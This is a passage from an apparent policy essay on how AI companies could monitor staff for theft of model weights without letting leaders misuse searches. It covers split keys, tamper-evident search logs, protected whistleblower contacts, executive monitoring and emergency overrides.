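The chief executive could also persuade or deceive the other holders. The table assumes that each holder the chief executive does not control has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to an improper request and an 80 per cent chance of being available within an hour for a proper one. The last column covers an inquiry into the chief executive, in which the holders the chief executive controls refuse to help.

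| Holders the chief executive controls | Chance of improperly unlocking a critic's name | Chance that the others can unlock the chief executive's name within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 94% |
| 1 | 18% | 82% |
| 2 | 49% | 51% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |

If three of the five holders must agree to unlock a name, a chief executive who controls two of them has to win over only one more. Requiring four would make that harder, but it would also let the same two holders block every inquiry into the chief executive.

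A leader who appoints three of the five key-holders defeats the system, so at most two should have jobs that depend on the chief executive. The remaining holders should have to agree to any replacement. In an urgent inquiry into a spy, the company has a 94 per cent chance of reaching three of the five within an hour, compared with 33 per cent for all five. Declaring an emergency doesn't reduce the number of keys needed, but if the company keeps a spare key for emergencies, whoever holds it can search the records without the key-holders.

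Replacing names with codes doesn't fully hide people's identities. *Proteus* (2026), a design for protecting the logs on personal devices, warns that anyone who sees the same code in logs over time can build a profile of the person behind it. It therefore encrypts the codes as well, with keys that change daily, and lets investigators see them only with the user's permission. A spy would refuse permission, so at an AI company the key-holders would have to give it instead.

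Aßmuth and colleagues' scheme also has a weakness. Once the groups have rebuilt the private key, anyone who keeps a copy can read every record it protects. A company could limit the damage by using a separate key for each employee and month.

### A log of every search

Managers can misuse staff records for years without anyone outside noticing. Aßmuth and colleagues recount that in 2020 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined the clothing retailer H&M €35.3 million over notes on its employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. Up to 50 managers could read some of the notes. The practice was discovered only because a configuration error made the notes visible to the whole company.

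A search log records who searched, whose records they opened, what they looked for and why. To reveal tampering, software adds a digital fingerprint to each entry, calculated from all the earlier entries. A board committee and an outside auditor each receive a copy of the latest fingerprint. If anyone later changes or deletes an earlier entry, the fingerprint recalculated from the log will no longer match their copies.

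Fingerprints can't reveal a search that nobody logged. "Transparent decryption", described in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023), addresses this by having each key-holder use their share of the key only after the request has appeared in the log. Researchers have proposed using it to hold police accountable when they carry out search warrants. In *SafetyPin* (2020), a design for encrypted backups, the hardware also requires chosen auditors to have signed the latest fingerprint before it completes a recovery.

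A leader might try to control the log. *Decentralized Inverse Transparency With Blockchain* (2023) warns that an employer can tamper with a log it holds centrally, and proposes spreading copies across a public network. A leader could more easily choose friendly auditors. *SafetyPin* concedes that some organisations may show their logs only to auditors they have picked, or to nobody. If the log went to both a board committee and an auditor, a leader would have to win over both.

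Logging each search of the records takes almost no time, so it wouldn't give a spy time to escape, and a company has no good reason to switch logging off in an emergency.

The company could also let employees see searches of their own records. *VAMS* (2018) describes a log in which people can find the requests that concern them, while others can't link those requests to them. A spy could use such a log to learn of an inquiry, so the company would have to delay the notice until the inquiry ended, perhaps for at most six months unless the outside approver agreed to extend it. Even with a late notice, the three dismissed researchers would have learned which of their records OpenAI had searched, and whether the search began before or after any suspected leak.

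Publishing totals for searches would help other staff judge whether the company targets critics. If 2 per cent of staff had formally raised a concern but made up 30 per cent of the people whose records were searched, the company would have to explain the difference. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, wants companies to publish similar figures on how employees use whistleblowing channels and what happens to their reports. OpenAI had not committed to this by December 2025, according to Transformer.

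### Searches that start with the weights

A company could also forbid searches of personal records until there is an alert about the weights, such as an unusually large transfer or an attempt to avoid two-party authorisation. This would stop leaders from picking a critic and then looking for an offence. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the four employees it dismissed of copying weights, so on the public evidence this rule would have prevented it from searching their messages.

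It would also have hampered the inquiry into the hidden recorder, which began without a weight alert and relied partly on queries to AI tools. A company would need to allow other grounds for a search, such as physical evidence or a warning from the FBI. Thefts of training methods may leave no such evidence. If the company broadened the grounds to catch them, more would depend on the approver's judgement.

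False alarms would sometimes give leaders an excuse to search a critic's records. If the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of people with access each month, and ten people with access are critics, there is a 70 per cent chance that it flags at least one critic within a year. A leader could raise that chance by lowering the alert threshold, or by giving a critic a task that involves moving a large file.

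The first alert should therefore give access only to the transfer records. If an approved task explains the transfer, the inquiry ends without anyone reading messages. The outside approver should also have to agree to any change in the definition of an alert, though a leader who appoints that approver could still widen it.

The rule allows a search of the records as soon as there is an alert about the weights, so it causes no delay when someone is copying them. Declaring an emergency without such an alert would not allow a search.

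### Contacts that searches leave out

Even a justified search could expose an employee's conversations with a regulator, a lawyer or an approved evaluator. To keep these from investigators, software could check the recipients' addresses on each of the employee's messages against a protected list and leave matching messages out of the results.

Whistleblower law suggests whom to put on the list. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that California protects employees who report legal violations to a government agency or inside the company. Federal trade-secret law also lets employees disclose secrets in confidence to officials and lawyers to report a suspected violation. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would cover reports of security gaps that could let someone steal weights. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold,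 2025) notes that the bill would not protect employees who report dangers to the media or watchdog groups.

An exclusion based on these laws would cover government agencies, lawyers and internal reporting channels. The company would have to add evaluators such as METR on its own initiative. If its leaders controlled the exclusion list, they could remove an evaluator as soon as relations worsened, so a body outside management should control it. Removing a name should affect only messages sent afterwards.

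The software must also hide the fact that messages have been withheld. If a search result read "four messages withheld", leaders would know that the employee had been talking to a lawyer or regulator.

A spy could exploit the exclusion by placing an accomplice at an approved evaluator, taking over an evaluator's email account or setting up a fake law firm. The company could reduce the risk by listing only addresses it has verified. It should also keep egress limits on excluded messages, which would stop anyone from using them to send out the weights.

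But a training recipe would fit in one attachment. Software could compare attachments with files marked secret and send any match to an outside lawyer who does no other work for the company. The lawyer would read the message, and would alert investigators only if the recipient had no legitimate reason to receive the file. A spy who reworded the recipe could probably still evade the software. The company would have to accept some risk of its methods leaking so that staff could seek advice in private.

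In an urgent case, the company could hold back a suspicious attachment for a few hours while the outside lawyer reads it. A leader who declares an emergency should not be able to lift the exclusion, because that may be when staff most need to contact a regulator.

### Monitoring executives and protecting the security team

If executives are monitored in the same way as other staff, alerts about senior executives should go directly to the board committee and the outside auditor. Otherwise, a chief executive to whom the head of security reports may receive alerts about their own activity. The auditor could also handle material that ordinary analysts shouldn't read, such as merger plans.

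*AI Security Priorities* recommends that AI companies employ Facility Security Officers, who specialise in vetting and compliance. US defence contractors already have them. These officers are still employees, so their independence depends on who sets their pay and who can dismiss them. A company could give both powers to the board committee and have the officer meet regularly with the committee without the chief executive present.

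This arrangement fails if the chief executive chooses the committee's members. An outside auditor on a fixed-term contract would be harder for the chief executive to control, especially if the company had to explain to a regulator why it ended the contract early.

The spy might also be an executive, so security staff need the authority to suspend a superior's access within minutes, without that person's permission. Executives should not be able to switch off their own monitoring, even in an emergency. If the records from an executive's account stopped arriving, the software could alert the auditor.

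### Emergencies

A company can often stop a thief without reading anyone's messages, by blocking a transfer, suspending an account or cancelling a badge. According to Forlini, Korbak said that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building when OpenAI dismissed him. If the records show encrypted codes instead of names, software could suspend the account behind a code without revealing to investigators whose it was.

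Two security officers might have the power to suspend anyone on full pay for up to 72 hours, and a longer suspension would need the outside approver's consent. Egress limits would also give key-holders time to meet by slowing a theft of the weights, which would take ten days in the earlier example. However, someone can send out a document in seconds, and a search afterwards can't recover it.

Some cases require an immediate search, for instance when an accomplice may still be copying files. An emergency override could let investigators start before the outside approver has decided, but they would still need three key-holders and an entry in the search log. The approver would review the search the next day. If the approver found no good reason for it, the company would have to delete what it had copied, use none of it for discipline, and tell the employee.

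A time limit alone wouldn't stop a leader from using a false emergency against a critic. A language model could probably read six months of one employee's messages in minutes, well within a 24-hour limit. Restricting the override to one person's logins and file transfers over the past week would be more effective. Those records would help find an accomplice but reveal much less about the employee's opinions.

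A leader could also declare one emergency after another. To prevent this, the company might require the board committee to approve any second declaration made within 90 days of the first. A leader who had appointed the committee could get around this rule too, but an outside auditor could at least see from the search log how often the leader had declared emergencies.

### Which designs already exist

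The table compares each design with the SL5 Standard and with the most similar system elsewhere. The separate document on sensitivity levels may contain further safeguards.

| Design | SL5 Standard | Nearest system elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Outside approval of each search | Legal and privacy staff advise on monitoring; no approval from outside management | Court warrants for police searches |
| Split keys for names | Split keys are an option for sensitive operations, mainly on the weights | A 2024 research proposal for staff login records |
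| Tamper-evident search log | Tamper-evident logging for checks on AI chips, but not for searches of staff records | Research designs for backups and requests for confidential data |
| Searches only after a weight alert | No such limit | None known; an untested proposal |
| Excluded contacts | None in the main personnel rules | Legal privilege protects some talks with lawyers; untested for evaluators |
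| Equal monitoring of executives | Every position has a sensitivity level; no separate route for alerts about executives | Internal auditors who report to a company's board |
| Emergency override with later review | Companies should consider the risks of waiting for a second approval; no later review | US emergency wiretaps, for which investigators must seek a court order afterwards |

A company that adopts the SL5 Standard could apply some of these designs without waiting for a new version. The standard (Thiergart et al.) lets a company require two people's approval for certain actions. The company could add searches of staff records to those actions and require one of the two approvers to come from outside management.

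US government programmes also restrict how security teams handle personal data. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2018), from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives guidance on encrypting, anonymising, disclosing and deleting such data, including records of foreign contacts, personnel security files and polygraph reports.

AI companies have published less about protecting staff from improper searches. OpenAI released its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, but Transformer found it quite general, with little detail on how it protects employees who use it. It is unclear whether any leading AI company uses outside approval, split keys or tamper-evident logs for searches of staff records.

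Aßmuth and colleagues had not yet built a prototype when they published their scheme. An AI company could test a similar system with drills. In one, an employee would pretend to steal a file, and the company would measure how long three key-holders took to respond. In another, an executive would invent a pretext for unlocking a critic's name, and the auditor would count how many key-holders agreed. The measured results could replace the invented figures of 80 and 20 per cent in the example above.
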